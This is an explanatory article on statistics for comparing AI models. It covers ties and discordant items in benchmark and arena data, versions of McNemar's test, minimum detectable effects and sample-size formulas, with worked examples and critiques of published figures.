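# Ties, non-discriminating items and effective sample size in model comparison

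## What are ties, and why do they matter when models are compared?

A common way to compare two AI models is to give both the same questions and see which gets more right. Suppose models A and B each answer 1,000 questions. A gets 880 right and B gets 868, so A leads by 1.2 percentage points. Their results differ on only 48 questions, and on the other 952 both models are right or both are wrong. To judge how strongly the lead suggests that A is the better model, we have to decide whether the sample size is 1,000 questions or 48.

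The same difficulty comes up when people do the judging instead of an answer key. Visitors to a website read two chatbots' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one, but a large share vote for neither. A question or vote that favours neither model is a tie. Ties matter because counting all the questions or votes can make a comparison look better supported than it is.

### Two kinds of data

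A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Each question or task is an item. If the rule allows only right and wrong, every item falls into one of four cells for a given pair of models. These numbers fit the example:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 850 | 30 |
| **A wrong** | 18 | 102 |

The 30 items that only A gets right and the 18 that only B gets right are discordant. The other 952 are concordant, or tied. The discordance rate, p_d, is the share of items that are discordant for this pair of models, here 48 out of 1,000, or 4.8%. The 850 items in the top left cell add the same amount to both scores and the 102 in the bottom right add nothing to either, so A's lead of 12 items is 30 minus 18.

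This table can't be worked out from the total scores. With 880 and 868 right answers, the two models could differ on as few as 12 questions, all in A's favour, or on as many as 252, with 132 going to A and 120 to B. A leads by 1.2 points in both cases, but the 12-to-0 split is much stronger evidence that the lead is not due to chance. Distinguishing the two cases requires the results for each item, and an analysis that compares the models item by item is called a paired comparison.

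The other kind of data is votes. The best-known source is Chatbot Arena, a public website that began collecting them in April 2023. A visitor types any prompt, reads the answers of two anonymous models side by side and votes for the better one (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*). The site shows the models' names only after the vote. Visitors who are unsure can choose "tie" or "both are bad" instead. The organisers turn the votes into a ranking. Other platforms that work this way are also called arenas. For any two models, the votes give counts of wins, losses and ties.

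Each vote is effectively a separate item, because visitors supply their own prompts. Hardly any prompt comes up for more than one pair of models, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a database entry for one of the platform's later releases. The four buttons correspond only loosely to the four cells of the table. An answer key determines whether both answers are right, whereas a visitor who presses "tie" reports only that neither answer seemed better. Another visitor might have preferred the clearer of two correct answers.

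### Where ties come from

Some items are too easy or too hard for both models being compared. These items are non-discriminating for that pair because they provide little or no evidence about which model is better, though they may separate a different pair. If two models each get 99% of 1,000 questions right, each misses ten, so they can differ on at most 20 questions. The same limit holds if each gets only 1% right.

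Easy prompts have a visible but modest effect on how often votes are tied. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty of the prompts in 3,000 arena battles from 0 (easiest) to 5. A draw was 37% more likely on prompts rated 0, while harder prompts showed no significant departure from the average. This supports the idea that overly easy prompts lead to tied votes, but gives no particular support to the idea that overly hard ones do.

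Ties also come from coarse scoring. Right-or-wrong marking is the coarsest scale, but a finer one does not always help, because the grader may not use all of it. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) examines GPT-5 as an LLM judge, a language model that grades answers or picks the better of two. The judge could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and 67% of the pairs of answers received identical scores. The researchers then showed the judge both answers together and asked which was better, with a tie still allowed. On 3,662 pairs whose separate scores had tied although the reference measure of quality favoured one answer, the judge now picked a side 97.9% of the time, and its accuracy was 78.5%. So a good part of those ties came from the scale, since the judge could often identify the better answer when it compared the two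 directly, though it also got a fair number of pairs wrong.

Identical scores are fairly common elsewhere. *TODO* (2024), a paper on training models with preference data that includes ties, found them in 17.0% of the pairs in one LLM-scored collection.

A judge may also miss a difference that exists. Someone who does not program is unlikely to notice a bug in one of two pieces of code, and may well press "tie". Arena visitors can continue the conversation until a winner emerges, which should remove some of these ties, but they are not required to.

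Voters may also be able to choose "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) models the voter as having a minimum quality threshold and rejecting both answers if even the better one falls below it. Under this rule, the two answers need not be equally bad. A voter can think one is clearly worse than the other and still choose "both are bad", in which case the vote doesn't record that preference.

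### How common ties are

Roughly a third of arena votes favour neither model, if "both are bad" counts as a tie. Tang and colleagues put draws at roughly 30–40% in each of three datasets: 106,000 battles between text chatbots, 24,000 between models that search the web and 30,000 between models that interpret images. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) reports 20.5% ordinary ties and 11.4% "both bad", or 31.9% together, for 5,103 single-turn battles from the search arena. An early Chatbot Arena release had 29.4% ties, according to *TODO*.

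*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) reports 20.4% ties in 1.37 million Chatbot Arena comparisons, but the slides for its conference talk put ties at over a third of the platform's data. The "both are bad" votes probably explain most of the gap. In the public log of about 1.8 million votes up to August 2024, Chen and colleagues find 18.7% ordinary ties and 17.0% "both are bad" votes, which together make 35.7%. Excluding the "both are bad" votes leaves about 1.49 million, of which 22.5% are ordinary ties. That share is still slightly above 20.4%, and the total is some 120,000 votes larger than the paper's. An earlier version of the log could account for the remaining difference, and *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) states that the framework's data came from one. This explanation is inferred from the arithmetic,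 but no other fits the two figures as easily.

The same log can therefore yield a tie rate of 35.7% if "both are bad" votes count as ties, 22.5% if they are excluded, or 18.7% if they stay in the total as a separate outcome. Practice varies, so a tie rate is not much use unless the rule behind it is stated. The platform's own release of 140,000 conversations, described in LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, records "tie" and "both_bad" separately, so users can choose how to count them. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) excludes the "both bad" votes and treats a tie as half a win for each model. The Stanford database codes a tie as 0.5 but "both bad" as 0, the same as a loss.

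That caution applies to the lowest tie rate in this literature. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median of 11.4% across Chatbot Arena pairs with at least 200 decisive votes each. A median over pairs need not equal the share of all votes, but 11.4% is low enough to suggest that it counts only ordinary ties.

The rate also varies between pairs of models. In the same analysis, the median rises to 21.1% among pairs whose decisive votes split almost evenly. Bakshi and colleagues, who count every kind of tie, find 35% for unrelated models, 44% for two versions of one model and 43% for two sizes from the same generation. A laboratory testing whether its new version beats the old one is therefore comparing the kind of pair that ties most often. However, it is still disputed how much closeness in strength produces ties. Tang and colleagues sorted individual battles by the gap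 between the models' ratings and found that the chance of a draw hardly changed, except for a slight fall at the largest gaps.

The tie rate can change even for a fixed pair of models. Chen and colleagues followed models whose versions never changed. In fourteen pairs that were often compared in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The additional "both are bad" votes replaced decisive votes, while the share of ordinary ties held steady. Someone who plans a new round of voting using last year's tie rate could therefore get fewer decisive votes than expected.

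Smaller arenas also have ties, sometimes with a different meaning. In the arena behind *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, visitors choose the sloppier of two texts or mark both as sloppy. They marked both in 378 of 1,587 votes (24%), and these votes count as draws in the ratings.

### Statistical terms

A few standard terms describe how much evidence a comparison holds. They are all based on the idea that the 1,000 questions are a sample from a much larger set of possible questions, and that a different sample would have given somewhat different scores.

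The **standard error** is the typical size of that variation. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For A's score of 88.0% on 1,000 questions, it is about 1.0 percentage point. Because n is under the square root, halving the standard error requires four times as many questions.

A **confidence interval** is a range calculated from the standard error. The usual 95% interval runs from about two standard errors below the measured value to two above it, here from 86.0% to 90.0%. If the measurement were repeated many times with fresh samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

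Suppose that A and B had answered two separate sets of 1,000 questions and their scores had stayed the same. The standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 1.5 points, larger than either model's own standard error because both scores vary. The 95% interval for A's lead would run from −1.7 to 4.1 points, so it would not rule out that B is better.

The **p-value** is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equally good. Here it is about 0.42, so the difference is not statistically significant by the conventional threshold of 0.05. This does not mean that there is a 42% chance that the models are equal. It also does not show that they are equal, because a sample too small to detect a real difference would often produce a p-value this large.

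**Power** is the chance that a test detects a difference of a stated size if that difference exists. If A's true lead were 1.2 points, this test would reach significance only about 13% of the time. The **minimum detectable effect** is the smallest true difference that a test of a given size detects with a stated power, usually 80%. With the 0.05 threshold, it is about 2.8 standard errors of the difference, or 4.2 points here. An evaluation of this design with 1,000 questions per model would therefore usually miss a true lead of one or two points.

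A and B answered the same questions, but the calculation for separate sets does not account for this. A paired comparison does, and its result depends mostly on the 48 discordant items.

### Meanings of effective sample size

"Effective sample size" generally means the number of independent observations of a stated kind that would give the same precision as the data in hand. Writers have different kinds of observation in mind, so we can't use the term alone to decide whether the sample is 1,000 or 48.

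- Some mean the **number of discordant items**. For A and B that is 48.
- Others mean the **sample size after a correction for dependence**. If the 1,000 questions came in groups of ten about the same text, a model that misread one text could lose several questions at once, and the set would hold less information than 1,000 unrelated questions. This correction applies even to a single model's score, where there is no second model to tie with.
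- In psychometrics, the study of how tests measure people, the unit can be an **ideal item**, one whose difficulty suits the test-takers and which separates stronger from weaker ones sharply. The effective sample size is then the number of ideal items that would supply as much information as the actual test.

The three numbers can differ greatly for the same benchmark, and correcting for one problem does not correct for the others. For example, the 48 discordant questions could come from a handful of texts and so provide fewer than 48 independent observations.

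## Do tied items carry any evidence?

Tied items carry almost no evidence about which of two models is better, but they have a large effect on the estimate of how much better it is. Models A and B split their 48 discordant items 30 to 18 and tied on the other 952. The effective sample size is 48 for deciding which model is better, but all 1,000 items count when estimating how many points separate them.

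### McNemar's test

Quinn McNemar's *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions* (1947) introduced the standard test for paired right-or-wrong results. Suppose that A and B are equally good, so that either model's result on an item could just as easily have been the other's. We could then toss a coin for each item and swap the two models' results on heads, and the new table would be as likely as the one we have. Swapping changes nothing on items that both models got right or both got wrong, so the coin tosses only affect which model wins each of the 48 discordant items. Ding's *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) derives the test in essentially this way.

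Write b for the number of items that only A gets right and c for the number that only B gets right. If the models are equally good, b behaves like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. It should come out near (b + c)/2, with a standard deviation of √(b + c)/2. The gap between the observed and the expected number of wins, in standard deviations, simplifies to

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

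We would expect A and B to have 24 wins each, give or take about 3.5, and A has 30. That gives z = 12/√48 = 1.73 and a two-sided p-value of 0.083. The number of ties does not appear in the formula.

Treating the same scores as if they came from separate sets of questions gave a p-value of 0.42. The paired p-value is much lower because both models answered the same questions, so neither could have had an easier set. With the same total scores, a 12-to-0 split of the untied questions would give a paired p-value of about 0.0005, and a 132-to-120 split would give about 0.45.

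Arena votes fit the same formula, with A's wins as b and its losses as c. But a "tie" verdict does not always make a tied item. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compares ways of reducing bias in LLM judges on 400 pairs of answers, and the reference label for a pair can itself be "tie". Its McNemar's test compares right and wrong judgments, so if one version of the judge correctly calls a tie and the other picks a winner, the item is discordant.

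### At least six discordant items

The formula for z relies on a normal approximation, which is poor when there are few discordant items. The exact version of the test adds up the coin-toss probabilities directly. If there are n discordant items and all of them favour the same model, the two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, which is 0.0625 for five items and 0.031 for six. With fewer than six discordant items, the exact test cannot reach p < 0.05, however many items the benchmark has. For example, two models that each miss two questions out of 10,000 can differ on at most four, so the test cannot find a significant difference between them at the 0.05 level.

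Each item that goes the other way raises the requirement:

| Items won by the trailing model | Items the leader must win | Discordant items in total | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 8 | 9 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 10 | 12 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 12 | 15 | 0.035 |
| 4 | 13 | 17 | 0.049 |

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains the test with a made-up case that matches the second row. On 20 instances, a repair method fixes eight failures of plain prompting and breaks one success, and the two methods agree on the other 11. The nine discordant items are enough for significance because they split eight to one.

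Six is the minimum, and a study planned around it would usually fail. *Judging the Judges* estimates that its own comparisons need roughly 40 to 50 discordant pairs for 80% power. The number needed depends on how uneven the true split is, which the sample-size formulas in the next section take into account.

### Exact, mid-p and asymptotic versions

The exact, asymptotic, continuity-corrected and mid-p versions of the test are all in common use, and they can give different results on the same data. The asymptotic version uses z as above. The continuity-corrected version subtracts 1 from the gap between b and c before dividing, to approximate the exact test. The mid-p version subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value, which counts that split at half weight in each tail. The table shows the results for A and B, and what they would be if one more discordant item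 had gone to A.

| Version | p for 30 to 18 | p for 31 to 17 | Fewest discordant items that can give p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic | 0.083 | 0.043 | 4 |
| Mid-p | 0.085 | 0.044 | 5 |
| Exact | 0.111 | 0.059 | 6 |
| Continuity-corrected | 0.112 | 0.061 | 6 |

The exact test is conservative because wins come in whole numbers. With 48 discordant items, a 31–17 split gives p = 0.059 and the next split, 32–16, gives p = 0.029, so a 0.05 threshold has an actual false-positive rate of 2.9%.

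Fagerland and colleagues (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated the false-positive rates of four versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs, at a nominal level of 5%. The exact test's rate barely rose above 3% even with 100 pairs, and the continuity-corrected test was even more conservative. The asymptotic test exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but never went above 5.37%. The mid-p test stayed within 5% in every scenario and had almost as much power as the asymptotic test. They recommend mid-p for general use, accept the asymptotic test where small violations of the nominal level are tolerable, and advise against ever using the exact or continuity-corrected test.

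Recent AI papers tend to use the discouraged versions of McNemar's test. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) and *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which introduces a Yiddish language model, use the exact test. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) and *Judging the Judges* use the continuity correction. The choice often makes no difference to the conclusion. *PriorProof* (2026) compares a language model with its own measure of how novel a proof technique is, using 76 pairs. The measure alone was right on 8 and the model alone on 15. The exact p-value is 0.210 and the mid-p value would be 0.152, so neither is significant at the 0.05 level. The choice does matter in an example that Fay (2020) constructs to show the problem in *Exact McNemar's Test and Matching Confidence Intervals*, where a 9-to-2 split gives a p-value of 0.035 with the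 asymptotic test and 0.065 with the exact one.

There is still a case for the exact test when very few items are discordant. The rates Fagerland and colleagues report are averages over all the numbers of discordant pairs a scenario could produce. With exactly five discordant items, equally good models split them 5 to 0 in one direction or the other 6.25% of the time, and every such split is significant under the mid-p test. With exactly four, the asymptotic test gives a false positive 12.5% of the time. With 48 discordant items this hardly matters, and mid-p is the better choice.

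### The same 48 items with fewer ties

Now suppose the benchmark had only 100 questions. A still wins 30 and B still wins 18, but there are 52 ties instead of 952.

| | 952 ties | 52 ties |
|---|---|---|
| z | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Exact p-value | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| A's share of the discordant items | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Odds ratio for a given item | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| A's lead in accuracy | 1.2 points | 12 points |
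| Standard error of the lead | 0.69 points | 6.8 points |
| 95% interval for the lead | −0.2 to 2.6 points | −1.4 to 25.4 points |

Each item scores +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 for a tie. The lead, d, is the average of these scores. Their variance is p_d − d², so the standard error of the lead is √((p_d − d²)/n), where n is the number of items, including ties. Kartsonaki and Cox (2020) derive the same expression in *Matched Pairs with Binary Outcomes* and point out that ties enter it through n.

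Adding ties shrinks the lead and its standard error by nearly the same factor, so their ratio hardly changes. It falls from 1.79 with no ties to 1.76 with 52 and 1.73 with 952, then stays at 1.73 however many more are added. A test based on the accuracy gap would therefore give a p-value between 0.074 and 0.083 for any number of ties.

However, the two benchmarks have very different implications for anyone choosing between the models. The larger one practically rules out a lead above three points, and a lead that small may not justify a higher price. The smaller one is compatible with a lead of 20 points. A report that gave only the p-value, or only A's 62.5% share of the discordant items, would omit this difference.

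### What is being estimated

The **win share** is the chance that A is the model that succeeds when exactly one of the two does. Ties do not affect its estimate, so for 30 wins and 18 losses the 95% interval is about 48% to 75% with either number of ties. *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (2026) notes that the test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference, depends on the win share and not directly on the gap between the two success rates. The win share equals 1/2 + d/(2p_d), where d is A's true lead and p_d is the proportion of items on which the models differ. A true lead of 1.2 points therefore means a win share of 62.5% if the models differ on 4.8% of items, but only 52.4% if they differ on 25.2%.

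The **accuracy difference** is the lead d. Ties matter a great deal here because they count toward the total we divide by. This is also the easiest of these quantities to interpret, since a lead of 1.2 points means 12 more correct answers per thousand questions.

The **odds ratio for a given item** is model A's odds of success divided by model B's, where a 75% chance of success means odds of 3 to 1. The usual statistical model assumes that this ratio is the same on every item, although the items differ in difficulty, and that the two models' results are independent on any given item. If A succeeds on an item with probability P and B with probability Q, then A alone succeeds with probability P(1 − Q) and B alone with probability Q(1 − P). Dividing the first by the second gives exactly the odds ratio, whatever the item's difficulty. The estimate is therefore b/c, which again leaves out the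 ties. Here it is 30/18 = 1.67, with a 95% interval from 0.93 to 2.99.

An odds ratio of 1.67 can correspond to a large or a tiny difference in accuracy. If B has a 50% chance of answering an item correctly, A has a 62.5% chance, and the models get different results half the time. If B has a 99% chance, A has a 99.4% chance, and they differ only 1.6% of the time. A benchmark full of such easy items will have many ties and a small accuracy gap, even if the odds ratio is 1.67 on every item.

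The odds ratio for a given item is easy to confuse with the one calculated from the overall scores. A's overall odds are 880 to 120 and B's are 868 to 132, for a ratio of only 1.12, and this figure does depend on the ties. Aerts and Molenberghs (2024), in *Analyzing Matched 2 x 2 Tables from all Corners*, illustrate the difference with an opinion poll that asked 1,600 British citizens twice about the Prime Minister's performance. Between the two surveys, 150 people stopped approving and 86 started. The odds ratio within a person is 86/150 = 0.573, while the one from the overall approval rates is 0.849. On the logarithmic scale, these estimates are 4.1 and 4.2 standard errors from no change, so they give almost the same evidence that approval fell, even though they describe the size of the drop very differently.

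Ordinary logistic regression can also get the item-level ratio wrong. If the regression has one term for the model and a separate term for every item to allow for difficulty, and each item has only two results, it returns the square of the odds ratio, 2.78 instead of 1.67. Breslow and Day (1980), in *Conditional Logistic Regression for Matched Sets*, prove this for matched pairs in medicine and recommend conditional logistic regression, which avoids the bias by analysing only the discordant pairs.

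### The objections to discarding ties

Many people are uneasy about setting aside 95% of the data, as Kartsonaki and Cox acknowledge, because a large number of ties looks like a sign that the two sides are equivalent. Agresti and Min's review, *Effects and Non-Effects of Paired Identical Observations in Comparing Proportions with Binary Matched-Pairs Data* (2004), found that identical pairs can change the estimated size of an effect and its standard error, but have little or no influence on its statistical significance. The two benchmarks above fit this pattern. The 952 ties suggest that A and B are close in accuracy, which the narrow interval for the lead reflects, but they aren't evidence that either model is better.

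A Bayesian calculation gives the same result. With a uniform prior over the four cells of the table, the probability that A is the better model is about 96%, whether there are 952 ties or 52. The number of ties could change this probability only if the prior linked how often the models differ to which of them wins. Some arena rating systems assume that models of similar strength tie more often, so in those systems a tie carries information that McNemar's test ignores.

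Laurencelle, in *Pour la différence entre deux proportions jumelées, un nouveau test*, objects more strongly that McNemar's test rests only on the pairs that changed. He proposes a test on the full proportions and reports that it is more precise and powerful than the older methods. A test that uses all the pairs can beat the exact version of McNemar's test, but this doesn't necessarily mean that ties favour one side. Fagerland and colleagues also examined an exact test that considers every possible table with the same total number of pairs, ties included. In most of their scenarios, it had the same false-positive rate as the mid-p test, which ignores ties, and similar power. This suggests that the exact McNemar test loses power mostly because its p-values move in coarse steps, and that the mid-p test recovers this power without using the ties.

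#### Assumptions about item difficulty

Kartsonaki and Cox explain when ties could help estimate the odds ratio. Two models may tie on an item because they are equally able, or because the item is so easy or so hard that even a wide gap in ability would not show. Without an assumption about item difficulty, we can't tell these cases apart and have to discard the ties. If we assume that difficulty follows a particular distribution, the models' total scores, which include the ties, also provide information about the odds ratio.

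They compared the two approaches while treating the spread of difficulty as known. When the models were equal, discarding ties did not raise the variance, and lowered it by as much as 24% when difficulty varied. When the true odds ratio was about 7.4, discarding ties raised the variance by 8% to 54%. At an odds ratio of about 55, it made the variance roughly two to four times as large. Ties therefore help most when the models differ so much that a test is hardly needed to rank them. In practice we would also have to estimate the spread of difficulty, and Kartsonaki and Cox warn that corrections of this kind are likely to be fragile.

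#### Information from other variables

Tennenbaum and Kapelner (2026), in *Improved Conditional Logistic Regression using Information in Concordant Pairs with Software*, recover information from ties differently. Their method is for pairs whose members differ in measured characteristics, such as blood pressure, that also affect the outcome. It first estimates the effects of these characteristics from the tied pairs, then uses the estimates as a prior in a Bayesian analysis that compares the treatments using the discordant pairs. The method assumes that the characteristics affect the outcome in the same way in tied and discordant pairs.

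In the simulations, the gain in power was large only in small samples. With 50 pairs and a correctly specified model, power rose from 6–8% to 17%. With 250 pairs, the relative improvement was 2% to 3%. The small-sample figures somewhat overstate the new method's advantage, because the standard method produced false positives only about 1.5% of the time, compared with 5.5% for the new one. When the true relationship was nonlinear, the new method's false-positive rate with 50 pairs reached 6.8%, above the nominal 5%.

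Their example with real patients is less convincing than it looks. They compared heart disease in 2,971 people at two examinations about 12 years apart, and 2,718 of the pairs were ties. Standard conditional logistic regression gave a p-value of 0.9995 for the effect of ageing, while their method detected the effect easily. But the standard estimate was 26.57 on the log-odds scale with a variance of 39,800, which usually means that the fit has failed because the outcome is perfectly predictable. The outcome was a history of heart disease, which a person cannot lose, so the 253 discordant pairs probably almost all went from healthy to ill. If so, a plain McNemar test, which ignores ties, would also have detected the effect easily.

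The method adds little to an ordinary benchmark comparison. Both models answer the same question, so its topic, length and difficulty are identical within the pair. Breslow and Day show that a variable with the same value for both members of a pair cancels out of the analysis, so estimating its effect more precisely doesn't make the comparison between the models more precise. The method could help only with a variable that differs between the two attempts, such as the computing time allowed.

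#### Ties that hide opposite effects

*Randomization Inference for Matched Pairs with Binary Outcomes* (Wilson, 2026) gives an example in which ties weaken the evidence. Researchers form 1,000 pairs of similar units and treat one randomly chosen unit in each pair. In 70 pairs, only the treated unit succeeds, in 30 only the untreated one does, and the other 900 pairs tie. McNemar's test of the hypothesis that the treatment affected no unit gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.00004.

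Wilson tests a weaker hypothesis, that the treatment did at least as much harm as good among the treated units. Nobody knows how a treated unit would have done without treatment, so the treatment may have helped or harmed a unit even if its pair is tied. He finds the arrangement of these hidden effects that makes the hypothesis hardest to reject. Under that arrangement, the 70-to-30 split becomes 170 to 130, and the p-value rises to 0.012. The 90% interval for the average effect is about twice as wide as the textbook one.

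This problem does not arise when two models answer the same benchmark, because we see both models' results on every item. It would arise in a trial that paired similar users and gave each user only one of the models.

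## How many items does a paired comparison need?

The number of items needed depends on the size of the lead we want to detect and on how often the two models disagree. Models A and B disagree on 4.8% of items. If A's true lead is 1.2 points, a paired test needs about 2,600 items for an 80% chance of detecting it, so a 1,000-item benchmark is too small.

### The sample-size formula

We write δ for the true lead we want to detect, as a proportion, so 1.2 points is 0.012. Each item is scored +1, −1 or 0 as before, so the squared score is 1 on every discordant item and 0 on every tie, and its average is p_d. Since the average score is δ, the variance is p_d − δ². With N independent items, the standard error of the observed lead is √((p_d − δ²)/N).

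The result is significant at the 0.05 level if the observed lead is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. In 80% of samples, the observed lead falls no more than 0.84 standard errors below the true one. For 80% power, δ must therefore equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, and solving for N gives

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p_d − δ²) / δ²

The first factor is about 7.85. For A and B, N is 7.85 × (0.048 − 0.000144)/0.000144, or about 2,610. With 1,000 items, the power to detect a true lead of 1.2 points is 41%.

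| Discordance rate | Items to detect 1 point | Items to detect 2 points | Items to detect 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,920 | 970 | 430 |
| 10% | 7,840 | 1,950 | 860 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 3,920 | 1,740 |
| 30% | 23,500 | 5,880 | 2,610 |

Halving the lead roughly quadruples the number of items, while doubling the discordance rate only doubles it.

Other versions of the formula give similar answers. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* uses Miettinen's version for trials that give two medical tests to the same patients. For A and B, that version gives about 2,580 items.

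A one-sided test needs fewer items. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) proposes one to detect damage from compressing or speeding up a model. The test checks whether the original model wins more than half of the discordant items. Replacing 1.96 with 1.645 in the formula cuts N by about 21%, but such a test cannot show that the new model is better.

### The minimum detectable effect

If the benchmark already exists, n is fixed and the question is how small a lead it can detect. δ² is usually tiny compared with p_d, so we can drop it from the variance and rearrange the formula to get

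minimum detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × √(p_d / n)

For a benchmark of 1,000 items:

| Discordance rate | Minimum detectable effect | Discordant items | Typical split at that effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.25 points | 20 | 16 to 4 |
| 5% | 2.0 points | 50 | 35 to 15 |
| 10% | 2.8 points | 100 | 64 to 36 |
| 20% | 4.0 points | 200 | 120 to 80 |
| 30% | 4.9 points | 300 | 174 to 126 |

The benchmark can detect a smaller lead when the models rarely disagree, even though it then has fewer discordant items, because ties add no noise. If the models are equally good, chance typically moves the gap between their wins by about the square root of the number of discordant items, which is 4 or 5 items when 20 are discordant and about 17 when 300 are. A small gap is therefore easier to detect with 20 discordant items, but the leader has to win about 16 of them (80%), compared with 58% when there are 300.

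A low discordance rate therefore reduces the number of items needed if we fix the lead in points, but not if we fix the leader's share of the discordant items. For a given share w, the test needs about 7.85/(2w − 1)² discordant items, whatever the number of ties. That is about 200 if the true split is 60 to 40, 50 if it is 70 to 30 and 30 if it is 75 to 25. The effective sample size in this sense is the number of discordant items, so a benchmark with more ties needs more items in total. The 40 to 50 discordant pairs that *Judging the Judges* recommends for its own comparisons would suit a split of about 70 to 30.

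*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compares neighbouring models on a leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with 12,032 items. The top two, calme-3.2-78b and calme-3.1-78b, were 1.18 points apart and split 364 discordant items 253 to 111. The fifth and sixth, Reflection-70B and Arcee-Blitz, were 1.88 points apart but split 3,134 discordant items 1,680 to 1,454. Detecting a lead the size of the first takes 1,697 items, while detecting one the size of the second, though it is larger, takes 5,787.

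Small tests can detect only very lopsided splits. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, raised the number of pairs in its refusal test from 30 to 50 for this reason. But its expected number of discordant pairs is still only about 15, and an exact test would then need a true split of roughly 84 to 16 for 80% power. A 75-to-25 split would need about 30 discordant pairs, or 60% of the set.

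The lead is largest when the leader wins every discordant item, so it can't exceed the discordance rate, p_d. If the formula gives a minimum detectable effect larger than p_d, no possible lead is detectable with 80% power. At the 0.05 level, this happens when the benchmark is expected to yield fewer than about eight discordant items.

*PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, has about 26 items per language and uses a stricter significance level of 0.01, which changes the 2.8 to 3.42. For two systems that disagree on 25% of items, it calculates a minimum detectable gap of 34 points, which is impossible because the gap cannot exceed 25 points. Its decision not to rank systems within a single language is right, and the case for it is stronger than the 34-point figure suggests. On all 322 items, the same discordance rate gives a minimum of 9.5 points, which is possible.

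### What pairing gains

A paired comparison needs fewer items because models tend to fail on the same ones. A and B, with accuracies of 88.0% and 86.8%, disagree on only 4.8% of items. If their successes were independent, they would disagree on 22.0%, and the variance p_d − δ² would be the same as for two separate samples, so pairing would not reduce the number of items needed. At 4.8%, pairing reduces that number by a factor of about 4.6. Detecting a 1.2-point lead takes about 2,610 shared items, compared with 12,000 separate items for each model. With 1,000 items, pairing lowers the minimum detectable effect from 4.2 points to 1.9.

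The reduction varies widely in real data. Kotawala found a median reduction of 2.15 times, with a range of 1.33 to 5.39, across 40 comparisons on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely downloadable models. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) compared models with their compressed versions. At typical discordance rates, the reductions ranged from 2.3 times on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K to 14.7 times on the reasoning benchmark MuSR. Singh calculated these for equivalence tests, but the reduction is a ratio of two variances, so it also applies to tests for a difference.

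### Miller's formula and repeated answers

Kotawala describes the formula on the losing side of the 2.15-times comparison as Miller's (2024), from *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. This is a mistake. Miller does give a standard error for separate samples, but the section on power states that it assumes a paired analysis, and its sample-size formula subtracts the covariance between the models:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

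For a 0.05 significance level and 80% power, the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84. ω² is the variance across items of the difference between the models' average scores on each item. σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much each model's score varies when it answers the same item again, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers per item. With one right-or-wrong answer from each model, the three terms in the second bracket add up to p_d − δ², so Miller's formula matches the one above. The median of 2.15 fairly estimates the gain from pairing over separate samples, but not any improvement on Miller's formula.

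Miller's best-known example contains an arithmetic slip. For two models whose scores each have a variance of 1/12 and are correlated at 0.5, it gives the paired variance as 1/9, but the correct value is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12. Detecting a three-point lead would then take about 727 questions instead of the published 969. Miller's advice that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions is still a reasonable rough guide. With right-or-wrong marking and one answer per item, 1,000 questions are enough to detect a three-point lead if the models disagree on no more than about 11.6% of them.

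Collecting several answers per item can also reveal differences where single answers would tie. If A succeeds on an item 90% of the time and B 60% of the time, one answer from each will tie 58% of the time, but averaging many answers shows the 30-point gap. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, taking ten answers per question from each model instead of one lowers the minimum detectable effect from 12.9 to 6.8 points, after correcting the same slip. The gain from more answers eventually levels off because they do not reduce ω², whose contribution to the error shrinks only with more questions.

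Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimates the gap between two models needed for p < 0.05 on HumanEval, a coding benchmark of 164 questions, when models solve about half of them. The gap is 11 points with two separate samples, 8 with pairing, and between 2 and 4 with both pairing and averaging over many answers. Wang calls these minimum detectable differences, but a true lead of exactly that size would reach significance only about half the time. For 80% power, the figures rise to about 15, 11 and 3 to 6 points.

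### Estimating the discordance rate in advance

Planning a comparison requires an estimate of p_d before the results exist. It can't be lower than the lead, and it is rarely higher than the rate for two unrelated models of the same accuracy. For A and B, these limits are 1.2% and 22.0%, too far apart to be much use for planning.

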